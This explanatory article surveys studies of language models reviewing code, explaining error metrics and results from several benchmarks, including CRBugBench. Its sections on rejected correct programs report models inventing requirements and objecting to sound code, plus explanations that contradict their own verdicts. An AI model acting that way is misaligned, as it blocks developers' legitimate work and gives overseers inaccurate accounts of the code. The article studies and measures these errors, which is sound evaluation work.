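# Language models as code reviewers: what they catch, what they miss, and whether benchmark scores predict it

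## What a model code reviewer does and how its errors are counted

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change joins the project's shared code. The author uploads the change with a short description. A review tool displays it as a diff, i.e., the lines the change adds and removes, and colleagues comment on particular lines. The author then revises, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer approves the result. At Google, where essentially every change is reviewed, the reviewer approves a change with the tag "looks good to me", and the author cannot commit the code without it. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, a set of proposed changes submitted for review is called a pull request.

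Catching faults is only one purpose of code review. Google's engineers write that the company benefits more from checking that other engineers will understand a change years later than from checking that it is correct. They also value review for spreading knowledge through a team. Error counts for automated reviewers measure only whether the reviewer noticed a defect, meaning a fault that makes the code behave differently from what is required. A complaint about naming or layout may be fair, but it does not concern a defect.

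Researchers tried to automate parts of code review long before language models could write a readable review. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025 and found a clear shift towards peer review, the step in which a reviewer judges a change and comments on it. Of the 60 older datasets, 14 supported some form of peer review, compared with 22 of the 31 from the period of large language models.

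The author of the change may now be a language model too. Review by the model that wrote the code is called self-review, and review by a different model is called cross-model review. Self-review is apparently common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, and reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed it. The 47% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure how much code passes through self-review.

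In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying flags can expose false objections, but not defects the tool missed. To learn about those, an organisation has to track the defects that reach production, and only 22% of respondents said that theirs does.

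### A verdict or a list of comments

A model reviewer may accept or reject a change as a whole, and its verdict may decide whether the change is merged. It may instead write a list of comments, each describing a problem at a specific place in the code, and leave the decision to somebody else.

GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, leaves comments and gives a verdict. By default, according to GitHub's documentation, its comments carry a severity label of high, medium or low, and its review does not count toward the approvals that a pull request needs. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. Administrators can let Copilot turn that assessment into an approval that counts. This option is off by default, and a Copilot approval lapses when the author pushes new code.

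A team can also derive a verdict from the comments, for example by blocking any change that receives a high-severity comment. Each mistaken high-severity comment then holds up a sound change.

### What the reviewer can see and do

Suppose a shop wants to take ten per cent off every order of 100 euros or more, but the new code applies the discount only when the total is *greater than* 100. A customer who spends exactly 100 euros pays full price. A reviewer that sees only the diff has no reason to object. A reviewer that also has the written requirement can spot the mismatch. If nobody wrote the rule down, but an invoicing module elsewhere in the project already grants the discount at 100, the reviewer needs access to the whole repository to notice the conflict. A reviewer that can run code may place a test order for 100 euros and check the price.

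Experiments differ in what they give the model and what they ask it to do, and these differences affect what a score means. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave each model a written requirement and a Python implementation, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run anything. One prompt in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for review agents, gives the model the diff and its previous review, and asks for a complete revised list of bugs, each with file, line, explanation and severity. The prompt's heading tells the model to find what it missed, which implies that it missed something.

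Other experimenters use agents, which are models that can open files, search and run commands over many steps. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) placed the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a snapshot of the whole repository. They gave it the pull request's title and description but did not tell it that the change contained a bug. Their agents could run code but spent most of their steps reading and searching, so permission to run code is weak evidence that a reviewer ran any.

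Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, likewise gave the reviewer the repository, a command line and the text of the issue that the change was meant to resolve. They cut off the internet, where the reviewer could have looked up the official fix. They also withheld the hidden tests, which are automated checks that decide the score and that neither the author of the change nor the reviewer sees. A reviewer that could run these tests would only have to read off the result.

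### Counting verdicts

Experimenters score a verdict by comparing it with an answer key, which records whether the change is sound. The key may come from hidden tests, paired correct and buggy versions of one program, or bugs that developers later confirmed and fixed. Keys contain errors too (Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels on a second look), but scores are calculated as if the key were correct.

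A change is either defective or correct, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for a hypothetical reviewer that rejects 80% of defective changes and 10% of correct ones, in a batch of 100 changes of which 10 are defective.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective change | 8 (caught) | 2 (false acceptances) | 10 |
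| Correct change | 9 (false rejections) | 81 (rightly accepted) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A false acceptance is a verdict of "correct" on defective code, and a false rejection is a verdict of "wrong" on correct code. All the usual measures are ratios of the counts in these cells. The last two columns of the next table give each measure's value for the same reviewer when 10 in 100 changes are defective and when 2 in 100 are.

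| Measure | Formula | 10 defective | 2 defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | defective accepted ÷ all defective | 20% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | correct rejected ÷ all correct | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | defective rejected ÷ all defective | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | defective rejected ÷ all rejected | 47% | 14% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.59 | 0.24 |
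| Youden's J | share of defective rejected + share of correct accepted − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Precision, the share of the reviewer's objections that are justified, drops from 8 in 17 to about one in seven, although the reviewer behaves exactly as before. With 2 defective changes in 100 it catches 1.6 on average and wrongly rejects 9.8 of the 98 correct ones, so the false rejections swamp the catches. In general, if *p* is the share of defective changes, *r* the recall and *f* the false rejection rate, then

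precision = *p r* ÷ (*p r* + (1 − *p*) *f*).

More than half of this reviewer's objections are right only if more than one change in nine is defective. The share of defective changes is called the base rate. When a team's authors, human or model, get better at writing code, the base rate falls, and the reviewer's precision falls with it even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

In the first batch, 81 of the 83 changes the reviewer accepts are correct, or 98%, compared with 90% when there is no reviewer. A developer who has to answer the rejections may well think the tool is poor, even though fewer faulty changes get through.

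The study by Shen and colleagues provides measured rates for the same calculation. Its patches (code changes submitted as diffs) came from coding agents working on Django, a Python web framework. At its medium effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of 35 correct ones, so 29 of its 31 rejections were right, a precision of 94%. But the sample had a far larger share of wrong patches than agents normally submit. The researchers found that about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. They calculate that, at this base rate, the share of accepted patches that are correct rises from 83.3% with no reviewer to 90.9% with Opus. The same error rates imply that only about 65% of its rejections would be right. A benchmark's precision figure therefore applies to a real project only if the two have similar shares of defective code.

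F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also depends on the base rate, and its formula leaves out correct acceptances. A reviewer that rejected all of those 90 patches would be useless, but it would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 55 in 90, which gives an F1 of 0.76. Opus, with only two false rejections, has a lower F1 of 0.67.

Youden's J, a measure borrowed from the evaluation of medical tests, is the share of defective code rejected plus the share of correct code accepted, minus 1. A reviewer that always accepts scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always rejects scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin also scores 0 on average, however biased the coin, because whatever it gains on defective changes it loses on correct ones. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a negative score means that the reviewer rejects a larger share of correct code than of defective code. Plain accuracy, the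 share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even for a reviewer that accepts everything. If 2 changes in 100 are defective, that reviewer is 98% accurate. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares in J. It gives the same information as J, but chance is 0.5, so Opus's 0.735 at medium effort corresponds to a J of 0.47.

A buyer can't tell from J alone whether a reviewer is lenient, accepting much code whether correct or not, or strict. A lenient reviewer that catches half of the defective changes and never rejects a correct one has a J of 0.5. So does a strict reviewer that catches every defective change but rejects half of the correct ones. In the batch of 100 changes with 10 defective, the lenient reviewer misses 5 defects, while the strict one misses none but rejects 45 correct changes. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a missed defect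 could do, so both error rates should be reported alongside J.

Some reviews end without a verdict, which complicates the error count. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, let the reviewer accept, reject or abstain, and count a review with no decision as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. As a result, J can't be calculated by subtracting the two error rates from 1. For one of their reviewers, GLM-5.3-Flash, that subtraction gives about 0.08, but the correct value is −0.02. Undecided reviews account for the difference. Shen and colleagues instead count an unreadable verdict as a failure to accept, so it is a false rejection if the patch is correct and no error if the patch is wrong.

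### Counting comments

Lists of comments do not fit the two-by-two table, which records only one verdict per change. A reviewer might post five comments on a change that has one known defect, with one comment about the defect and four about problems that do not exist. The table counts this as a success because the change was defective and the reviewer objected, even though the developer investigated four false problems. On a sound change, the table shows a single false rejection whether the reviewer posts one mistaken comment or ten.

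Comments therefore need their own unit of error, the false alarm, which is a single comment that reports a problem that does not exist. False alarms cause problems in practice. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones. Pull requests in the study also took longer to close on average.

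J is of no use here either. It requires the share of sound items that the reviewer left alone, and there is no way to count the comments that a reviewer rightly refrained from making. That leaves recall and precision, with changed units:

- recall = known defects that the reviewer reports ÷ all known defects
- precision = findings that are real defects ÷ all findings

A miss is a known defect that the model doesn't report in any comment. Many benchmarks attach one known defect to each task. For these, recall is the share of tasks in which the model reports that defect. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) defines recall this way over 265 tasks with security flaws and counts a run that crashes or returns nothing as a miss.

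Recall on its own rewards volume, because a further comment can never lower it. One remedy is to cap the number of comments that count. Recall@k is the share of tasks in which the known defect appears among the reviewer's first *k* findings:

recall@k = tasks with the known defect in the top *k* findings ÷ all tasks.

Yang and colleagues have the agent rank its own findings by severity, and they treat *k* as a stand-in for the attention a developer can spare. A real bug ranked sixth counts as found under ordinary recall but missed under recall@5, so recall@*k* tests ordering as well as detection. Recall@1, which the vulnerability study calls Hit@1, represents a developer who reads only the top finding.

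Even recall@5 gives the same credit for one accurate comment whether it appears alone or with four false alarms. The vulnerability study therefore also counts findings per task, because someone must read each one. This count measures workload but doesn't distinguish real problems from false alarms.

Precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct, is laborious to measure because someone has to judge every comment. Usually this is a model judge, a language model that decides whether a comment describes the same problem as an entry in the answer key. If the key is incomplete, a correct comment about an unlisted defect will count as a false alarm. Some comments can't be verified either way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) counts these separately. Its error rate is the number of claims judged not real divided by all claims, including the unverifiable ones. In one set of 94 claims,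 the scorer could judge 87, so the treatment of the other seven could change the error rate by up to about seven percentage points.

Pooling comments from many files also distorts error rates. In that experiment, 29 of the 128 claims in one set came from a single file of 5,335 lines, so nearly a quarter of the claims behind any rate calculated over that set depend on how the reviewer handled one file.

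A reviewer may reject a defective change because of a fault it imagined, and a two-by-two table of verdicts will still count this as a catch. Shen and colleagues had two models classify the reasons given in 205 rejections of wrong patches. Most of the rejections named the defect that the failing test checks, which makes the study's catch rates more believable than they would be from verdicts alone, although no person checked the classifications.

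### Different names for the same errors

Papers use different terms for a reviewer's errors, and one reverses the convention used in medicine. A positive medical test means that the condition was found, so by analogy a defect would be the positive and a missed defect a false negative. Jin and Chen instead treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected and their "false positive" is a buggy program that it accepted. Shen and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false success" and use "false alarm" for the rejection of a whole correct patch, where others would mean a single mistaken comment. A false negative rate of 30% can therefore mean that the reviewer misses 30% of defects or that it rejects 30% of correct programs.

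## Why reviewers reject correct programs

Jin and Chen collected more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks and matched each written requirement with a correct Python program and a buggy one. The set includes 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), and 40 from QuixBugs, a set of classic algorithms with known bugs. For MBPP, they built the buggy programs themselves by joining a faulty fragment to the rest of the reference solution.

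Five models reviewed every program under three prompts. The shortest prompt calls only for a YES or NO on whether the code meets the requirement. The second calls for a verdict and then an explanation. The most detailed calls for a verdict and, if it is NO, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the two error rates on HumanEval under the shortest and most detailed prompts.

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
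|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

All five models became stricter, and Youden's J fell for each. GPT-4o was the most extreme case. Under the richest prompt, it caught the 4 buggy programs it had previously accepted but also rejected 77 more correct ones. Its false rejection rate on MBPP rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

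The middle prompt, which asked the model to explain its verdict but not fix anything, had less consistent effects. It made Mistral more lenient on HumanEval, where false rejections fell to 31.1% and false acceptances rose to 14.6%. Llama was strictest under this prompt.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of correct code by the main reason given. Nearly half (48.2%) were based on a supposed flaw in the algorithm, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error, such as < where ≤ belonged, and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. This classification suggests that the models mostly reported functional faults that did not exist, and that asking them to find and fix faults led them to report more.

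All three prompts put the verdict before any explanation. If a model does no hidden reasoning, the request for an explanation can influence its verdict, but the explanation itself can't. This may be why some explanations contradicted the verdict. That happened in 61 of GPT-4o's reviews, and in 93% of those it had rejected code that its explanation described as sound.

All of these rates are based on the assumption that the reference solutions are correct. Jin and Chen list this assumption as a limitation of their study, and it turned out to matter a good deal.

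### The same programs, newer models and an audit

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave the same programs and prompts to six newer models from six vendors. Under the richest prompt and with the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% for the original five models.

Farrag also found that the released MBPP tests checked no results. Each test defined a function containing three assertions, which raise an error when a result is wrong, but nothing called that function. Any program that loaded therefore passed, including all 533 reference solutions and 252 buggy programs. Once Farrag called the assertions, 507 reference solutions and no buggy programs passed. The reviewers ran no tests, so the mistake did not change their verdicts, but it kept the tests from exposing wrong labels.

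The 533 MBPP pairs contain only 91 different requirements. Each has a single reference solution that appears in about six pairs, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times. Eight MBPP reference solutions that failed stronger tests appeared 46 times in the original scoring. Of the 528 distinct MBPP programs labelled buggy, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompts tell reviewers to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them were identical to a reference solution with no known defect. If a reviewer followed the instruction and accepted one of these, it was scored as a false acceptance.

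Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest public tests and added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, giving an audited set of 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Counterexamples later exposed defects in 79 of the 424, nearly one in five. For example, one MBPP task that had passed the audit is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the reference solution returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A reviewer that rejects this program is right, but the rejection is counted as false because the program is labeled correct.

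Farrag then recalculated the rates using labels he had corrected by checking disputed programs against their written requirements. The table shows the false rejection rate in the original study and after each change.

| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
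| Six newer models, audited labels, Java included | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop is from the first row to the second, before any labels were corrected. Incorrect labels also inflated the original rates, but they can't explain why the older models rejected three times as many of the same programs. The models, sampling settings, system prompt and means of access all changed between the studies, and Farrag could not separate their effects.

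The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that some reviewer had rejected, so defective programs that every reviewer accepted may still count as correct. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. In 29 programs, the only fault appears at a numeric limit, for example when an integer overflows. If these programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% for a verdict alone and 8.7% with an explanation and fix.

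All six models in the replication rejected more correct programs under the richest prompt, which confirms the direction of the original finding. With the original scoring, the relative increase was also similar, a factor of 1.37 compared with 1.45 in the original. But the problem is smaller than the original study suggested, at least for current models. On the adjudicated labels, the richest prompt raises the rejection rate for correct programs by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). Farrag had decided beforehand that an increase below five points would not justify switching prompts.

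It also suggests that a model that rejects a reference solution may have found a real fault. Farrag's counts imply that about 285 of 406 such rejections under the richest prompt concerned the 79 defective programs. A reviewer can reject a defective program for a bad reason, but for 29 of the 39 defects confirmed in one systematic check, at least one rejecting reviewer had named the defect. Some of the "logic errors" and "boundary errors" in the original classification may also have been real.

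Reviewers wrongly accepted about 1% of the benchmark's own buggy programs under either prompt, but most of those programs contain a deliberately planted fault. The 79 defective reference solutions are a harder test because their faults are accidental. Six reviewers gave about 474 verdicts on these solutions under the richest prompt. If 285 were rejections, the reviewers accepted the defective solutions about 40% of the time. The true miss rate for such defects is likely higher, since most of the 79 were discovered only because a reviewer objected. Many of these defects are obscure, and a team might not care about some of them, but they show that a 1% miss rate on planted bugs doesn't guarantee a similar rate on accidental ones.

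Strictness still varied widely between models. On the audited labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of correct programs under the richest prompt, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, while the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8%.

### What a good rejection looks like

One of the QuixBugs programs computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its buggy version amounts to this:

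```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Here `a % b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`. Claude Haiku rejected the function and traced the call `gcd(35, 21)`, which leads to `gcd(14, 21)`. Since 14 divided by 21 leaves a remainder of 14, the next call is `gcd(14, 21)` again, and the function never returns an answer. Haiku's fix moved the remainder to the second position, giving `gcd(b, a % b)`. The calls then run through (21, 14), (14, 7) and (7, 0), and the function returns 7. A developer can check this in a minute without trusting the model.

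Most correct rejections also came with an accurate explanation and a working fix. Farrag ran the proposed fixes for buggy programs, and 93.1% passed the task's tests, and 85.1% did on the two most demanding test suites. Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault. Jin and Chen had reported a lower range, 38% to 75%, but they scored whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category for the bug, such as "missing logic" or "value misuse". A reviewer can point to the right line without naming that category.

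In a batch of 100 submissions with 10 buggy programs, Farrag projects that either prompt would catch 9.9 of the 10. The richest prompt would wrongly reject 5.3 correct programs instead of 3.3, but it would also supply 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. That seems worthwhile for a developer who reads the reviews, but a pipeline that uses only the verdict would get two more false rejections and almost no benefit. Even with the low adjudicated rates, about 35% of the richest prompt's rejections would be of correct code.

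### When the reviewer fixes code that works

A reviewer that wrongly rejects a program may also propose a fix. Farrag tested 406 such fixes to programs labelled correct in the audited set. With the fix applied, the program still passed the tests in 335 cases, failed them in 50 and did not run in 21, sometimes because the fix had changed a function's name or return type. The failures and programs that did not run made up 17.5% of the cases.

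The risk looks larger when the defective programs are excluded. Of the 121 fixes to programs that Farrag still considered correct after adjudication, 35 (28.9%, with a confidence interval of 14% to 44%) failed or did not run. The rate rises because many of the excluded fixes had repaired real faults in programs labelled "correct", which lowered the original failure rate. Fixes that pass the tests may still be harmful, since some MBPP tasks have only three assertions.

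### Using the fix to check the rejection

Jin and Chen's *fix-guided verification filter* uses a reviewer's proposed fix to test its rejection. If a reviewer says that a program is wrong and supplies a corrected version, running both versions can show whether the correction changes anything.

1. The filter acts only when the reviewer answers NO and supplies a fix.
2. GPT-4o generates extra test inputs that are meant to stay within the written requirement.
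3. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on the generated inputs.
4. It compares the results and either keeps the rejection or changes it to an acceptance.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use the benchmark tests alone and ask again, up to twice; keep the rejection if nothing changes |

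The buggy `gcd` never finishes and the fix returns 7, so the rejection stands. If a reviewer rejects the corrected `gcd` and only rewrites its recursion as a loop, the two versions always return the same number, so the filter accepts the recursive version.

The second row of the table is less reliable. A bad fix shows that the reviewer could not repair the program, but the program may still have been faulty. A reviewer might notice a real fault that no test covers, then break something else while trying to correct it, and the filter would accept the faulty original.

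In the original experiment the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose slightly in several cases, such as from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

There are two reasons to distrust these gains. In the released code, the MBPP assertions never ran, so a fix could not fail them. The filter also used the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key and which a real reviewer would not have for new behaviour. Farrag therefore re-ran the filter with the assertions working, and again with only the examples given in the requirement.

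With the full tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of the audited Python programs, lowering the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. Using only the public examples changed just one of those 195 decisions. The hidden tests evidently contributed very little, partly because MBPP's public and hidden assertions are the same. The filter also accepted 11 buggy programs that reviewers had rightly rejected. It accepted 19 when the MBPP assertions were not called, as in the original release.

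The filter removed a smaller share of false rejections than in the original study, but many of the rejections it kept were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on some generated input. Farrag examined these inputs and found 64 that the requirement allows. Under the requirement, the fix's output was correct for 57 of them and the original program's for 2. When he left out programs already shown to be defective, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections, or about half.

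*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) develops the idea differently, by training a verifier to score a reviewer's complaint before and after a repair aimed at the alleged defect, and again after an unrelated edit. If the complaint is valid, the repair should lower its score and the unrelated edit should not change it. The method distinguished defective code from its repaired counterpart with 77% accuracy, but because it is a separate method, this result is only weak evidence of how well the original filter works.

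Letting reviewers run code or see the results of running it helped less than one might expect. When Farrag showed reviewers the results of running the requirement's own examples, false rejection fell by 1.5 points on the audited labels, but the change on the adjudicated labels was too small to distinguish from zero. He also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had permission to run Python. It accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 labelled correct. The agent used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can't show that the original was broken.

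### Hardware code and the order of the answer

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found a similar imbalance when models reviewed hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules, with labels that Mahmud confirmed by simulation. In 97 pairs the bug is a real mistake by a code-generating model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it by hand. Each of the twelve models reviewing the code saw the specification and one module at a time, and could not run a simulation.

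Together the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%, while eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | False rejection | False acceptance | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 0.87 |
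| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.4% | 2.6% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% | 0.32 |

The reasons for rejection resemble those in the Python study. Some models invented requirements about timing or resets, some objected to legal Verilog features, and others got Verilog's rules wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct module with a stated confidence of 98%, claiming that an operation would cut a value to four bits, when Verilog widens the value to eight bits in that context.

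Some hardware labels were also wrong. In six of the original 120 pairs, the "buggy" module failed only because of how the simulator handles timing or initial values. These six pairs accounted for half of all apparent misses, and Mahmud removed them before calculating the rates above. All twelve reviewers were right to reject one of the remaining "correct" modules, because it does not match its specification.

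The five models that typically answered in fewer than 100 tokens had the five highest false rejection rates, between 29% and 59%. The other seven wrote or reasoned at greater length, and their rates were at most 16%. To test whether this was a coincidence, Mahmud changed his standard prompt, which asked for the verdict before the reason. The new prompt asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit step by step. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

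He then tried the two changes separately on the three models that had benefited most. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing while leaving the verdict first lowered it by about 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 13 points. In 15 responses to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then an explanation that reached the opposite conclusion. Putting the reason first corrected all 15.

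Jin and Chen found that asking models for explanations made them reject more correct code, while Mahmud found that reasoning made them reject less. Timing helps explain these seemingly conflicting results, because the models in Jin and Chen's study gave their explanations after the verdict, too late to improve it. Hidden reasoning may also be part of why newer models did better on the same Python tasks, but Farrag did not isolate its effect.

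Mahmud's study also suggests that low miss rates on planted bugs may understate how often reviewers miss real ones. For each of 42 designs, he compared a real bug from a code-generating model with an artificial one made by changing a single operator or value. In 504 judgments of each type, reviewers missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. Real bugs may be harder to catch because they are part of code that looks plausible as a whole, whereas an artificial bug often changes one visible token.

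### How far short programs resemble real review

The programs in all three studies are small and self-contained. The hardware modules have 6 to 134 lines, with a median of 22, and the Python tasks are single functions. Each program comes with a written requirement that is supposed to specify what the code should do. A reviewer of a real pull request often has to work that out from an incomplete issue and other parts of the project, so the rates measured here probably understate the difficulty of reviewing real pull requests. Many of the tasks are also old and public, and Mahmud warns that reference solutions for 97 of his 114 designs may appear in the models' training data.

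Even a single model's rejection rate varies across these small tasks. When asked only for a verdict, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 10.8% of the audited short programs labelled correct, but 1.8% on the hardware modules. The comparison is rough because labels, prompts and languages differ, but it gives little support to the idea that a model has one fixed level of strictness.

On real project code, the balance of errors can reverse. In the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, three Claude models rejected 6% to 20% of correct patches, depending on the model and effort setting, but accepted 45% to 78% of wrong ones. Some of those acceptances may have been right, because 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test of behaviour that the issue may not have asked for. The wrong patches were also harder to judge because they had all passed the project benchmark's ordinary tests, whereas the buggy programs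 in the short-task studies mostly fail theirs.

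## Finding bugs taken from project history in CRBugBench

CRBugBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses mistakes that developers made in large projects and later fixed, rather than short test programs. Each task is a real pull request containing one known bug, and the reviewer succeeds if one of its comments describes that bug. The researchers wanted to know whether a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision, is practical yet.

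Many earlier benchmarks scored a model by how closely its comments matched those of human reviewers. Yang and colleagues object that human comments include nitpicks and miss valid problems, so they count only bugs that somebody confirmed and fixed.

### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

The researchers started with 106 popular, actively maintained GitHub repositories in Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each had more than 2,000 pull requests and more than 200 contributors. For each language they chose one repository per application area, so the set ranges from databases to games.

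Half of the public tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged. To find these bugs, the researchers took discussion threads from code reviews, removed comments by bots and comments that the change's author had rejected, and sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads. A language model then discarded threads about style, naming, tests or refactoring, which left 865 bugs.

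The other half contain bugs that got past review. The researchers found these by starting with later pull requests that fixed a reported problem and working backwards using SZZ, a method named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ takes the lines that a fix deletes or changes and uses the project's version history to find which earlier change last touched them. For example, if a shop corrects its discount rule by replacing "greater than 100" with "100 or more", SZZ identifies the pull request that last edited that line as the source of the bug.

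Tracing a fixed line back to the change that last touched it often identifies the wrong change as the source of the bug, for example when someone has tidied the line since the bug appeared. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, tested six versions of the method on 76,046 pairs of fixes and faulty changes that developers of the Linux kernel had recorded themselves. Precision and recall were between 0.40 and 0.60 for every version. About 18% of the fixes only added lines, so there was no old line to trace.

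Yang and colleagues kept at most 12 bugs per repository, choosing those that SZZ linked most strongly to a single pull request. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether the earlier change had introduced the bug, which removed 432 of the 1,168 candidates. A last filter dropped vague bug reports and left 689 bugs.

The precautions make the labels more reliable, but they also exclude some bugs. If the shop forgot to check for negative totals and later added the check on new lines, SZZ would have nothing to trace, and the bug could not be included in the after-merge half. Such omissions may be harder to notice than a wrong line. If so, the benchmark makes agents look somewhat better at finding escaped bugs than they are.

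The public benchmark has 500 tasks of each kind, from 98 repositories, and the median change is 189 lines. The researchers built another 800 tasks in the same way from two proprietary repositories at one large company. These repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones. Their code was certainly not in any model's training data.

The agent reviews the version the human reviewer commented on if the bug was caught before merging, and the final version if it was found later. Human reviewers had already removed whatever they noticed from the final version.

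### Checks on the tasks and the judges

The researchers inspected 40 randomly chosen bugs to check whether each was a concrete defect that a reviewer could detect from the material provided. They judged 37 valid (92.5%, confidence interval 80% to 97%). If the same share holds for the whole benchmark and no agent can solve an invalid task, a perfect reviewer would score about 92%.

Three model judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, compare every finding with the known bug, and the majority decides whether the two match. On 40 reviews that the researchers also labelled by hand, the panel agreed with the researchers with a kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges also agreed closely with one another (0.95). Two of the three are also among the models being tested, but the majority vote limits the effect of any bias a judge has toward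 its own model family.

To keep agents from looking up the fixes, the researchers restricted internet access, deleted all later history from the repository and told the agents not to cheat. The internet restriction was evidently incomplete, because one agent retrieved about 25 archived web pages during a review. It used the pages to test the code, which is legitimate. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' logs found no cheating.

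### Better models and longer lists

The researchers ran ten models in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review prompt, mostly at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 did best, reporting 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered later. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall.

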